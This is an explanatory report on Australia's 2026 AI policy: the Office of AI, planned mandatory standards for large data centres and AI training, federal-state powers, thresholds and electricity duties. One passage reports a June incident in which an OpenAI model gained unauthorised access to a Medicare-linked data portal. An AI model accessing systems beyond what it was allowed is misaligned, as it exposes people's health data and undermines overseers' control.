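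Greens senator David Shoebridge, who wanted more government power over AI, called the Office "another door inside the PM's office for tech lobbyists to knock on" in The Daily Aus' *Prime Minister says he is setting up an “Office of AI”*. He said he would have preferred an independent regulator with strong legal powers. Both men spoke as if the new staff would be in the Prime Minister's own office, but they are public servants in his department. Shoebridge's worry about lobbying still applies to a department, particularly one whose task is to unlock training.

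Taylor's criticism is so far weak as a complaint about cost, because two senior officials and an unknown number of staff are a small addition to the public service. It is more persuasive as a complaint about duplication. A 2023 briefing note from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Large Language Models*, shows that the department was already advising the Prime Minister on AI and working with the industry department, Home Affairs and other agencies "to ensure a coordinated approach". Three years later, Albanese described the government's response as "issue-by-issue". If the same department had been coordinating AI policy all along, a newly named office may not change much.

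The Office has things the earlier arrangement seems to have lacked, including a named head, a bill to produce and a target of early 2027. Albanese argued that a single framework also imposes "a really important discipline on Government". I think this is the best part of his case.

 

Energy officials might want data centres near wind farms, for example, while water officials want them near a water recycling plant. The government can leave that conflict unresolved for years if it keeps the policies separate, but it has to resolve it to write a single bill.

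Several researchers made a similar case in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI governance at the University of Sydney, said that responsibility was scattered across regulators, institutes, plans and voluntary frameworks, and that someone had to take charge of all of it. She added that the Office would need speed, real expertise, adaptability and "teeth", meaning enforceable requirements and consequences when systems fail. The Office cannot impose these itself, so they would have to come from the bill. Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University pointed out that the economic, social, security and environmental goals conflict with one another. Putting them under one office makes it harder for each department to ignore the others' problems, though the conflicts remain.

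Six days after Albanese's speech, Britain decided to abolish its technology ministry and move AI policy, along with engagement with its AI Security Institute, to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). That goes further than Australia, where the industry department keeps its AI work and the safety institute. Britain's decision shows that another government saw the same problem, but it is too early to tell whether centralising helps.

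The Office also cannot stop the states from acting alone, though it can help Albanese prepare for a meeting with the premiers. In August, South Australia's premier, Peter Malinauskas, announced a royal commission (a formal public inquiry) into the wider effects of AI without consulting his federal colleagues, Middleton reported.

Albanese compared the Office with the coordinated approaches that governments took to civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s. Both comparisons support coordination, but in both cases the government also acquired legal powers. Parliament passed the Air Navigation Act in 1920, and a branch of the defence department was soon licensing pilots and registering aircraft. But in 1936 the High Court held that the Commonwealth had no general power over flights within a state, so the states had to pass matching laws.

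The regulation of genetic engineering is the closer parallel. For most of the 1990s, an expert committee supervised genetic engineering under voluntary guidelines, much as the government relied on voluntary guidance for AI until 2026. In 1999 the government set up an interim office inside the health department, which helped prepare the Gene Technology Act 2000. The Act created an independent regulator who can license work with genetically modified organisms and act against people who break licence conditions. The Office of AI is at roughly the stage the interim office was, but in July the government gave no sign that it would turn the Office into a regulator.

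## What the Australian Standards for AI would cover and what they leave out

The Australian Standards for AI, which the Office is designing, would be legal requirements, unlike most standards, which are technical documents that companies can choose to follow.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard in the usual sense, a guide that two international standards bodies published in 2023 on how organisations should manage their AI systems, for example by deciding who is responsible for them, assessing risks and correcting faults. An auditor can certify that a company follows it, and customers may ask for the certificate, but the law does not require companies to follow it. A government can make such a document binding by referring to it in legislation, as Australia does with parts of the technical standards for bicycles and children's cots. The Australian Standards for AI could make an existing method of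 measuring a data centre's water use binding in the same way.

The 2024 guardrails would also have become law, but they dealt with high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Corrs described the new standards as "not a reboot" of the guardrails and as broader in scope. The standards would cover more subjects, including electricity and water, which the guardrails did not address. But they would apply to far fewer organisations, because many businesses use AI but only a few build large data centres or train advanced models.

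### From expectation to obligation

The standards would turn the March 2026 Expectations for data centres into legal duties. *From Principles to Power Points* (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a Clayton Utz note published the day after the speech, calls this the most significant change and lists what the government had not yet decided.

| Question | March 2026 Expectations | Planned standards | Left open in July and August |
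| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to comply? | Nobody | Owners of new large data centres, and companies that train AI in Australia | How big a "large" data centre is, and which training counts |
| Who checks? | Federal officials, when they decide which applications get priority | A body that can verify compliance | Which body |
| What follows from a breach? | At most, a lower place in the queue | Legal consequences | What the penalties are and who imposes them |

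Suppose a developer gets priority for a 200 MW centre by promising to pay for a new wind farm, then abandons the wind farm once the centre is running. Under the Expectations, the developer loses nothing, because it has already had its faster assessment. Under a mandatory standard, it would be breaking the law, and a regulator could fine it or take it to court.

In *Nine governments, one rulebook*, a note on the National Cabinet meeting of 26 August, Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026) expected governments to enforce some of the duties by letting data centres connect to the transmission network only if they complied. New South Wales had said it would legislate this, and the state's transmission company already had a policy requiring data centres to meet several of the proposed obligations before connecting.

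Refusing a connection is a powerful sanction because a data centre cannot run without one. It works less well once the centre has opened. The duty to reduce demand on hot evenings lasts for the life of the centre, but disconnecting a centre that hospitals and banks rely on would be a drastic response to one breach, so the law will probably need smaller penalties as well.

The wording also has to become more exact. Guidance can ask developers to use non-drinking water "where possible", but if a breach carries a fine, developers need to know whether "possible" includes paying for an $80 million recycled-water pipe. Some of the Expectations may be too vague to turn into binding rules, or the government may not want to do so. In March it asked the big providers of computing power to give Australian start-ups access on favourable terms, but Albanese did not repeat the request in July.

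### What the standards would include

In July the government named three subjects for new legal rules: large data centres, the training of AI models in Australia, and the use of creators' works. It described only the data centre rules in much detail.

In their joint release, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton included "AI training" in the framework but did not explain what companies would have to do. The National Cabinet agreement in August referred to conditions "associated with delivering AI training", a phrase Mansour and colleagues found unclear. The government presumably means large-scale training of advanced models, although taken literally the term includes a student's experiment on a laptop. Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, appointed in August, used the narrower meaning in November when it recommended conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia,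 according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet includes strong copyright protections in its description of the standards, but these may end up in a different statute. Maddocks' *Commonwealth Government announces Australian Standards for AI* (2026) points out that the consultation on AI and copyright might lead to changes to the Copyright Act. Creators would not care which law contained the protections, but companies would have to follow two laws and perhaps deal with two regulators.

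Corrs also thought the framework would extend to the workforce, education and national security, which seems too broad. Albanese said other ministers would continue their work on these subjects and the Office would bring it together, but he did not promise rules on them as part of the standards.

On 10 November, the government announced legal duties for frontier AI companies and a new regulator to enforce them. The announcement followed a June incident in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*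 also lists risk assessments and published safety frameworks among the duties.

It is not clear whether these duties will be in the same bill as the data centre rules. White treated the regulator as part of the initiative Albanese launched in July. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expected the legislation in early 2027, when the standards bill is also due. But EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had not set a date.

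### What the government leaves to other laws

Most uses of AI fall outside both sets of rules. Five days after Albanese's speech, six ministers published a list of five AI consumer safety priorities. Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, said the government would:

- legislate a digital duty of care, under which AI companies have to design their services to be safe and act early to prevent harm
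- consult on a second round of privacy reform
- pursue AI safety at work through a forum of government, employers and unions
- examine changes to consumer law to deal with surveillance pricing (using data about shoppers to decide what to charge them) and agentic commerce (AI agents that buy things for people)
- develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies

Only the duty of care came with a promise to legislate. Fraser (2026), a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, objected in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* that most of the list were old policies that had been waiting for months or years. The government had committed to the duty of care in late 2024. A royal commission had recommended rules for automated government decisions in July 2023, after investigating Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands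 of welfare recipients. Fraser also found it odd to make consumer law a priority nine months after a Treasury report had found that law basically fit to deal with AI. But a law can work as intended and still allow a new practice that the government wants to stop, such as surveillance pricing, so the priority contradicts the report less than it seems to.

Fraser saw the duty of care as the possible bright spot because it could apply to many kinds of harm. The government introduced a bill for it in Parliament in October. The bill set minimum safety standards for social media, games, apps and AI chatbots, with penalties of up to $109.2 million, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*. Parliament passed it in late November, as So reported in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026).

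Privacy reform is moving more slowly. Some rules from a 2024 privacy law start on 10 December 2026, but the second round is still under consultation. It may include a test of whether a company's collection and use of personal data is "fair and reasonable", according to Mondaq's *TMT trends 2026*. In the version from the government's earlier review of the Privacy Act, the test would apply even if the customer had clicked "I agree". That could matter for AI training, which often uses data that people provided for another purpose.

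Consumer law already bans misleading and unconscionable conduct, and unfair terms in standard contracts. In 2024 the government also promised to ban unfair trading practices, to stop companies from manipulating customers without telling them anything false. For example, a company might use an AI sales assistant that makes cancelling a subscription so exhausting that people give up.

### Four cases

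Suppose a bank's software refuses a nurse a home loan. The Australian Standards for AI would not apply, because the bank is only using AI, not operating a large data centre or training an advanced model. (If the bank trained the software itself, a very broad definition of AI training could include it, but the government presumably does not intend that.) It is still illegal for the bank to refuse her because of her sex or race, and lending law requires it to check that customers can afford their loans. Mansour and colleagues noted that the banking regulator, APRA, has also told boards and senior executives what it expects of them on AI. From 10 December, the bank's privacy policy must disclose automated decisions that significantly affect people, including what data the bank uses and how automated the decisions are. None of this gives the nurse a general right to learn why the software refused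 her or to have a person reconsider. The seventh guardrail of 2024 would have required the bank to give her a way to challenge the decision.

Companion chatbots used by children are also outside the standards, but the digital duty of care applies to them. The bill passed by the House of Representatives on 28 October included an amendment from Kate Chaney, an independent MP, that expanded its list of harms. The amendment added chatbot behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters a child's dependence", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which quoted the Guardian. The dependence has to be "in place of human relationships". This probably covers a companion that tells a child it understands her better than her friends do and asks her to stay online, but it should not cover a maths tutor that congratulates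 her on a correct answer. Children can still use chatbots under the amendment, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

The third case is a model that an American company trains in Texas and sells in Sydney. The July plan's conditions on training would not apply to it, and the Texas data centre would not have to support the Australian grid. If the company ran the finished model in a large new Australian data centre, the rules on power and water would apply to the data centre but not to the model.

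The November announcement changed this. The new duties would apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, wherever they train their models. They would not apply to a small Texan firm that sells software for sorting job applications, because that software is not a frontier model. It is unclear whether a foreign laboratory with no Australian office would be "operating" in Australia if it published an advanced model for anyone to download and a Sydney company ran it on its own computers.

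A new 300 MW training site in western Sydney would almost certainly be subject to all three parts of the July plan. If its owner were a frontier company, the November duties would apply too. The site would also need the usual state approvals, because National Cabinet agreed that the national standards would complement state planning rules. New South Wales has also proposed its own charges. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *NSW data centre guidelines and network connection consultation paper* gives an entry bond of $30,000 per megawatt and a network upgrade fee of $200,000 per megawatt in the Sydney, Newcastle and Wollongong area, or $100,000 elsewhere in the state. At those rates, the site would need a $9 million bond and pay a $60 million fee, or $30 million if it were built outside that area.

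The company could avoid the conditions on training by training its model in Texas and using the Sydney building only to run it, though the company would still have to meet the power and water rules. Strict conditions on training could therefore leave Australia with the data centres but not the AI development that Albanese wants.

### The criticism that rules on use are missing

The Lowy Institute argued that the standards should also deal with AI systems themselves, particularly in government decisions, workplaces, health, justice and defence, where errors can cause serious harm. It wanted the government to decide what evidence people should have before they trust such a system. It also argued that having a person in the process is not enough unless that person understands the system well enough to question it, has the authority to reject its recommendation, and remains accountable for the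 decision. A loan officer who has 30 seconds per application and has to explain every disagreement with the software to a manager would not meet that test.

Fraser criticised the government for dropping the guardrails with almost no explanation, after two and a half years of consultation and expert advice had found existing laws inadequate.

A week before the July announcement, Charlton defended relying on existing regulators and laws, but said the laws would be "strengthened, where they need to be", according to MLex's *AI safety not the brake on opportunity but the enabler* (2026). Maddocks explained that the government distinguished everyday harms, such as those from automated decisions, from new kinds of risk from frontier systems, such as an AI system pursuing goals that nobody intended.

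King (2026), of the Productivity Commission, supported part of this reasoning in *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions*, arguing that data centres, model training and the use of AI are separate issues with different challenges. A law about power lines need not include rules for using AI to diagnose cancer, so leaving the use of AI out of this bill is not in itself a mistake.

The reply is convincing only if the other laws improve. They have for children's chatbots, where Parliament passed a law within months of the government seeing a problem. For the nurse who was refused a loan, the government has promised consultation on privacy but nothing that replaces the right to challenge a decision. The November announcement also weakens the claim that existing regulators are enough, because the government decided that frontier models needed new duties and a new regulator. It decided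 this after a model had got into a government portal, whereas the guardrails were meant to work before something went wrong.

The parliamentary committee's final report in November also supported an AI safety regulator and asked the government to encourage employers to consult workers before introducing AI tools. The report made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, and none is law yet.

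### The claim to be first in the world

Albanese said that Australia would be the first country to bring "these issues" into a single national framework. The joint release claimed more specifically that no government had yet legislated such a framework for large data centres and AI training. Austrade, the government's trade and investment agency, makes the claim less precisely in *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*, which advertises a "world-first" AI framework to foreign companies.

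Matulionyte (2026), in *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?*, called Albanese's claim overstated, mainly because the European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on high-risk ones. Assessing creditworthiness counts as high-risk, so the Act would cover a loan like the nurse's, but the Australian standards would not. Developers of general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties on new general-purpose models since August 2025. But in 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties, including those for credit assessments, from August of that year to December 2027 or later.

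South Korea is a clearer counterexample to Albanese's wording than the EU, which is not a country. Unlike Australia, it already has a single national AI law in force, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 and covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and loans. Companies have to manage the risks, provide for human oversight and tell people when they are dealing with AI. Matulionyte, a legal scholar at Macquarie University, considered the rules much less strict than Europe's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $30,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

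Neither law makes data centres finance new power plants or pay for water pipes. The South Korean Act does mention AI data centres, but to support their construction. Some countries regulate data centres through other laws, such as Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, which introduced binding requirements for efficiency and renewable power. Australia would therefore not be the first country with national rules on data centres' energy use either.

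Australia could become the first country to combine rules on the power, water and location of large data centres with conditions on AI training in one national law. That claim would be stronger if the same law protected creators' works, but those rules may end up in the Copyright Act. Calling the framework "single" also overstates how unified it would be, because developers would still have to follow each state's planning rules. The bill is not due until early 2027, so another country could pass such a law first.

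## Which data centres count as large, and how federal and state rules fit together

The Australian Standards for AI would apply only to "large" data centres, and in July and August the government did not say how large that was. The September consultation brought numbers. Mills (2026), in *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW*, reports three bands of capacity, with an extra rule for companies that have several sites:

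| Capacity | Reported federal duties |
| --- | --- |
| Below 30 MW | None |
| 30 to 100 MW | Baseline energy and water requirements |
| Above 100 MW, or a portfolio of 150 MW in total | Heavier duties, including community engagement and workforce development |

International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) also gives 30 MW as the starting point. The thresholds may still change, because the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) invited comment on them, among other topics, in *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026), the notice that opened the consultation.

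PM&C's consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), lists five requirements for large data centres. The centres should contribute to the energy transition, minimise water use, impose no net costs on consumers and communities, engage with local communities and councils, and help build skills. According to Mills, the energy and water requirements apply to the middle band, and the top band must also meet those on community engagement and skills. The rule against net costs could belong to either band, but it probably applies to both, since a 90 MW centre that left households to pay for its substation would impose the kind of cost the government wants to avoid.

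The 30 and 100 MW thresholds also appear in the electricity rules. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules for the national grid, has drafted technical standards for how data centres behave when the grid's voltage or frequency is disturbed. According to PV Tech's *Australia’s AEMC proposes new standards to prevent data centre blackouts*, network companies could choose whether to apply the standards to data centres below 100 MW on local distribution networks, but the standards would apply automatically from 100 MW. If both sets of rules keep the same thresholds, developers will be able to use the same size categories for both.

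Most of the capacity companies want to build is probably in the top band. The 44 projects Charlton counted in New South Wales were seeking a total of 11 GW, an average of 250 MW each.

### What capacity means, and whether existing sites count

A data centre's capacity can be measured in several ways. Its IT load is the power its computers can draw. Its total load also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, which might add 30% to the IT load. Its connection capacity is the most power the network company has agreed to supply. Many centres also open in stages, so a site with 20 MW running today may have approval for 120 MW.

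Mills and International Business Times give the thresholds without specifying whether they mean IT load or total load, and the choice could determine whether a site is covered. For example, a centre with an IT load of 28 MW and a 30% overhead has a total load of 36.4 MW, so it would be exempt based on IT load but covered based on total load.

Other governments have chosen different measures of size. New South Wales proposes to apply its new network rules from 15 MW of rated connection capacity, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth. Britain's draft planning policy sets a threshold of 100 MW of rated IT load, as EconoTimes' *Commons Panel Examines Planning Rules for Large UK Data Centers* (2026) reports. Crossing the British threshold would move a project into the planning process for nationally significant infrastructure, whereas crossing Australia's federal threshold would add duties and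 leave the planning decision with the state.

Connection capacity is easy to check because the figure is in the developer's contract with the network company. But it would miss a centre that makes its own power. A 120 MW centre with gas turbines on site might need a grid connection of only 25 MW, and would then avoid the water duties as well as the energy ones. Counting the planned build-out would cover centres built in stages, but companies announce many stages that they never build, so the law would need to count only the stages that a state has approved.

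Albanese has said the rules would apply only to new proposals, and Climate Control News also describes the duties as falling on new data centres. That would exclude most existing centres, but it leaves unclear how the law would treat their expansions, which the March 2026 Expectations covered. For example, an owner might add 10 MW to an existing 25 MW centre. The owner would have no federal duties if the law counted only the addition, but might have to find new power supply for computers already running if it counted the whole 35 MW site.

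The law also needs to define when a project counts as "existing". That could be when the state approves it, when the developer signs a connection agreement, or when construction starts, and these can be years apart. The earlier the cut-off in a project's life, the more of the current rush of proposals would be exempt.

### Four examples, and how to stay under a line

A 28 MW site would have no federal duties under the reported tiers, provided that 28 MW is the figure the law uses. In New South Wales, it would be well over the state's proposed 15 MW threshold. At the state's proposed rates, its owner would put up a bond of $840,000 and pay a network fee of up to $5.6 million. The network company would also have to be able to make the site cut its grid demand by a quarter, or 7 MW, for up to two hours when the grid is under stress.

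The owner of a 60 MW site would have the baseline energy and water duties but no federal duties on community engagement or training, although the state could impose its own. The owner of a 120 MW site would have the baseline duties as well as the federal duties on community engagement and training.

The operator with three 55 MW sites is a harder case. Each site is in the middle band, but their combined 165 MW is over the 150 MW line, so the heavier duties would apply. They might apply to all three sites or only to the one that took the operator over the line. If two of the sites were already running when the law began, it would also matter whether existing centres count towards the total. If they do, the new site gets the heavier duties. Otherwise, it has the same duties as a newcomer's first site, and companies that built early keep an advantage over those starting in 2027.

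The portfolio rule presumably exists to stop companies from splitting their projects, but its 150 MW threshold still allows some splitting. The developer of the 120 MW centre could instead build two 60 MW centres on neighbouring blocks, which would put both in the middle band and keep the portfolio under 150 MW. The saving would be small, because the energy and water duties apply in the middle band too. Two centres may also need two substations and two sets of backup equipment, and few developers would pay for those to avoid the duty to train apprentices.

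Developers have a stronger incentive to stay under the 30 MW threshold, where the expensive duties begin. Five buildings of 29 MW have a combined capacity of 145 MW, almost as much as the three 55 MW sites, but would have no federal duties if the law treated each building as a separate centre. A sixth building would bring the total to 174 MW, which is over the portfolio threshold. The reported tiers do not show whether the six buildings would then be covered, because each is still too small to be covered individually.

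A developer could also split the ownership by putting each building into a different subsidiary, or by selling one to an investment fund and leasing it back. An AI company could rent 50 MW in each of four co-location centres and have no portfolio of its own.

The National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting Act 2007, a federal law, already deals with similar problems. It has one threshold for a single facility and another for a whole corporate group, and it treats activities that form a single undertaking as one facility. Under a similar definition, the two neighbouring 60 MW centres would count as one 120 MW centre. The Act also measures the energy a company uses or produces over a year, so a company cannot avoid the thresholds by describing its capacity differently. But nobody knows a data centre's annual use until it has opened, when it is too late to choose a different site.

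### Who approves a data centre now

No single authority approves a data centre in Australia. The developer needs planning approval, a grid connection and water, and sometimes one or two federal approvals.

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that large data centres in New South Wales are "state significant development", so the state assesses them instead of the local council. Corrs' description of the 15 MW threshold implies that this process already applies to centres of about that size or larger. The NSW Government published data centre guidelines in August and plans to review them every year. It says developers who meet its performance measures and talk to planners early will get faster and easier assessments.

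Victoria, which already has more than 50 data centres, usually sends major proposals to its planning minister. Mallesons' *AI data centres in Australia* reports that a fast-track program there recently approved a $1 billion hyperscale centre in 75 days. In September the Victorian Government published *The Sustainable Data Centre Action Plan* (2026), which sets out the state's own rules and plans on land use, energy, drinking water and jobs.

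South Australia has a data centre strategy too, and handles approvals through its planning pathway for essential infrastructure, according to Gilbert + Tobin.

The Commonwealth becomes involved mainly through environmental and foreign investment approvals. A project may need the federal environment minister's approval if it could significantly affect something that federal environmental law protects, such as a threatened species or an internationally important wetland. One data centre project backed by solar, wind and batteries drew 481 submissions in that process after a campaign against its gas plans (Williamson 2026, *EPBC fields tsunami of submissions on renewables-backed data centre*). Foreign investors may also need the Treasurer's approval. Gilbert + Tobin mention press reports that the government was considering adding its data centre expectations to that review, which would give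 them some force without a new law.

At present, a locally owned 60 MW centre on an old industrial block in Melbourne might need neither approval, so its owner could build it without the Commonwealth's permission.

### Which constitutional powers the Commonwealth could use

Planning, electricity and water supply are not on the Constitution's list of federal subjects, so Parliament would have to base the standards on a listed subject.

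The most useful subject is probably corporations. Section 51(xx) allows laws about foreign corporations and about trading or financial corporations formed in Australia, which would include nearly every data centre operator. The High Court read this power very broadly in 2006, when it upheld the Howard government's Work Choices laws, which regulated employment conditions at companies across the country. On the same reasoning, Parliament could probably order a company to underwrite a wind farm before it opens a data centre. The Commonwealth's position is much stronger than it was in 1936, when it lost the case about flights within a state.

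The federal Parliament has other powers it could use. Section 51(v), on postal, telephone and "other like services", supports federal telecommunications law and may extend to data centres. The external affairs power lets Parliament pass laws to carry out treaties, and helped the Commonwealth stop Tasmania from damming the Franklin River in 1983. Parliament can also impose a tax, or give the states money on condition that they change their rules. In the two self-governing territories, it can legislate on any subject.

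Federal power also has limits. Section 100 of the Constitution prevents the Commonwealth from using its trade and commerce power to take away a state's reasonable use of river water for conservation or irrigation. The High Court has held that federal law cannot seriously interfere with a state's ability to function as a government.

Chris Bowen, the federal energy minister, said that the Commonwealth could override states that refused to make data centres add renewable power. Mansour and colleagues doubted that it could have done so. Both may be partly right. The Commonwealth could probably impose the duty on a company in Brisbane even if the Queensland government objected. It would have much more trouble making Queensland's planning officials check compliance, or telling the state how to run its own power stations.

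Bowen can also act without the new bill. The eastern and southern states run their common grid under the National Electricity Rules, and a minister can ask the AEMC to change those rules. In August he began that process so that large users would pay for the network expansions they cause, according to MinterEllison's *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery* (2026). Hannam (2026) reported in *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off* that Bowen proposed another change in October, which could require data centres without enough firm power to switch off to help the grid. Western Australia is outside this grid, so rules made this way would not cover the whole country.

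### What National Cabinet agreed on 26 August

The official communiqué, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026), records the leaders' agreement that AI is a generational opportunity if Australia harnesses it properly, and that large data centres have material effects on energy, water and land use "that need to be managed". According to the communiqué, the Commonwealth will introduce a framework of "minimum requirements", develop consistent mandatory standards with the states and territories, and design its law to "complement, not duplicate" their planning and approval processes.

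Mansour and colleagues described the agreement more generously, as a commitment by nine governments and the first time that all of them had committed to a common set of mandatory standards. The Victorian Government wrote that National Cabinet had agreed that large data centres require such standards. These are fair descriptions of the political agreement, since the communiqué carries the names of all nine leaders. But no state promised in the communiqué to change a law or give up a power. Queensland and the Northern Territory also won a concession on renewable power, according to Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026).

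It is hard for national requirements to be both "minimum" and "consistent", because each of the eight state and territory governments could add different requirements of its own. Albanese wanted national rules in order to prevent such differences, though a minimum would at least stop states from undercutting one another.

The phrase "complement, not duplicate" could mean at least three things for a developer who wants to cool a 120 MW centre in western Sydney with recycled water:

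- The governments divide the subjects. The Commonwealth decides how much drinking water the centre may use, and New South Wales decides about noise, traffic and the height of the building.
- The governments share one assessment. State planners check the water plan against the federal standard while they consider everything else, and the Commonwealth accepts their answer.
- The developer satisfies both governments separately, with two water plans and perhaps two inspectors.

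Mansour and colleagues expect the national standards to apply on top of the state regimes, so developers would have to comply with both. Dividing subjects cleanly between the two levels of government is difficult because the communiqué includes land use, which state planners decide, among the national standards. Sharing one assessment has a precedent, since the Commonwealth can already accept a state's environmental assessment in place of its own.

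The bill will also have to deal with conflicts between federal and state rules. If the federal standard allowed the centre two million litres of drinking water a day and the state allowed one million, the company could obey both by using no more than one million. The state limit would then normally remain valid, but it would be invalid if Parliament meant the federal standard to be the only rule on the subject. Parliament often includes a clause in federal laws stating which it intends. That clause may affect developers more than the exact position of the 30 MW line.

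### From the consultation to the bill

The consultation ran for three weeks, from 18 September to 9 October. PM&C also held targeted meetings with interested groups and kept working with the states. The consultation paper set out proposed requirements rather than a draft law, so respondents could say that 30 MW was too low but could not yet comment on how the law would define it.

In July the government aimed for early 2027, and National Cabinet repeated that date in August. It was still the expected date when Mills wrote about the consultation in late September. That leaves about four months, including the Christmas break, between the last submissions and the first sittings of the new year. In that time the Office of AI has to settle the thresholds, choose a body to check compliance, agree with the states on who assesses what, and instruct the drafters.

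The task also grew in November, when the government promised the new duties and regulator for frontier AI companies and the parliamentary committee on AI delivered its recommendations. If the government puts the frontier duties into the same bill, a dispute about model testing could delay the rules on water and power. Separate bills would avoid that, but some companies would have to read two new laws at once. Labor does not have a majority in the Senate, so Parliament could also change the bill's thresholds.

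The New South Wales government introduced its bill on network costs on 5 August, three weeks before National Cabinet met. According to MinterEllison, the bill would let the state depart from the ordinary national rules on network pricing and access. In *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026), Mallesons expected network companies to start controlling connections in line with the proposed reforms even before they became law.

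### Faster approvals or a second layer of rules

PM&C's consultation paper repeats the July promise to speed up approvals for developers, who would have to accept binding conditions. The Commonwealth can impose the conditions by law, but it has much less control over the approvals because the states run most of them.

The federal government could speed up its own approvals. According to Mallesons, a foreign-owned data centre generally has 12 months to begin operating after it gets investment approval, or 24 if the Treasurer extends the period. Building one takes longer than that, so investors have to apply for extensions or fresh approval. A longer period would remove some paperwork without weakening any standard. Federal and state governments could also agree in advance on zones where eligible data centres would not need separate federal environmental approval, although Mallesons think those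 plans are still some years away.

The benefit would be uneven. A foreign company that wants to build a 120 MW data centre next to a protected wetland currently needs two federal approvals, and could save many months. The local owner of the 60 MW centre on the industrial block needs none, so a federal standard would be one more thing to prove unless the state can check it as part of the planning application.

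Faster planning decisions may not save much time. The Victorian approval took 75 days, while it takes about 33 months to get an Australian data centre running, according to the Carnegie figure that Walker cited. Mallesons call power the primary bottleneck. Developers have filled the connection queues with speculative requests, many of which will never lead to a building, and network companies cannot easily tell which ones to plan for. The obligations in the national standards may speed things up more than the promised streamlining. A developer who has to underwrite a power plant before connecting is less likely to hold five places in the queue for one project, so the serious projects behind it would move up.

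The Business Council of Australia wants to keep state and council planning and avoid a separate Commonwealth process, according to The Queenslander's *Don't scare off data centre investment* (2026). It proposed a "single front door" to coordinate the existing approvals. Mallesons suggested a more modest federal "approval sherpa" to guide investors through the state systems with standard maps of the steps.

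A single front door can coexist with mandatory standards if the states check compliance, but consistency then becomes harder to guarantee. Planners in Sydney and Adelaide could interpret the same requirement for efficient water use differently. A federal body would apply it more evenly but would add another office to deal with. The government could reduce the inconsistency between states by setting numerical standards, such as litres of drinking water per megawatt-hour, which leave officials little to interpret.

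Even then, the number of rules will fall only if the states drop some of their own. The New South Wales proposals alone cover grid connections, network costs, planning approvals, environmental regulation and water infrastructure (Corrs Chambers Westgarth, 2026). They would apply from 15 MW, half the federal threshold of 30 MW. The National Cabinet agreement does not require the state to raise its threshold to match, or to withdraw a rule once a federal one covers the same subject.

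## The electricity obligations on large data centres

Data centres use about 2% of the electricity on Australia's grid, and the United States Studies Centre (2026), a research centre at the University of Sydney, gives a projection of 6% by 2030. That matches the latest central forecast from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid in the eastern and southern states. Bowen (2026), in *Improving cost recovery arrangements in the National Electricity Market*, cited the forecast when he asked for new rules on network costs. AEMO forecasts that data centres will reach almost 10% of total demand by 2050, equivalent to a fifth of everything the grid supplies today. The forecast growth rate of about 25% a year would triple their demand in five years, so growth would have to slow to about 6% a year after 2030 to match the 2050 figure.

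The forecasts could easily be wrong. The AEMC's *Data centre energy obligation* (2026) cites a 2025 study for AEMO that put data centres at about 12% of demand as early as 2040. Developers apply for the largest load they might need, and new centres fill slowly as customers install their equipment, so actual use is well below contracted capacity.

The pressure on the grid is also concentrated in a few places. Bowen says Transgrid, which runs the New South Wales transmission network, is in advanced talks to connect 8 GW of data centres in western Sydney. The whole state uses 7.5 to 10 GW on an average day. The United States Studies Centre says a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, while big renewable projects and network upgrades typically take five to ten years or more.

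None of the electricity duties Albanese promised is law yet, but the AEMC has designed a version of them at the request of the country's energy ministers. The AEMC (2026) reported that on 28 July the ministers welcomed its advice and agreed to work on rules requiring data centres to offset their demand with new renewable generation. Governments still had to decide whether to use legislation, new electricity rules or both. The AEMC's staged timetable runs for about two and a half years, so some duties may begin long after Parliament passes the AI bill.

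### Underwriting new supply

A data centre has clearly underwritten new supply if it signs a 15-year contract to buy the output of a planned wind farm and the developer uses the contract to get a bank loan. The same is true if it pays for its own solar farm.

The AEMC proposed a looser obligation, under which the owner of a new data centre would buy certificates known as REGOs (Renewable Electricity Guarantees of Origin). Each certificate represents one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity and can record which generator produced it and when. Every year, the owner would surrender enough certificates from new generators to cover the centre's electricity consumption over the past year. The Clean Energy Regulator, a federal agency, would check them. An owner who fell short would pay a penalty for each missing certificate, perhaps double its market price.

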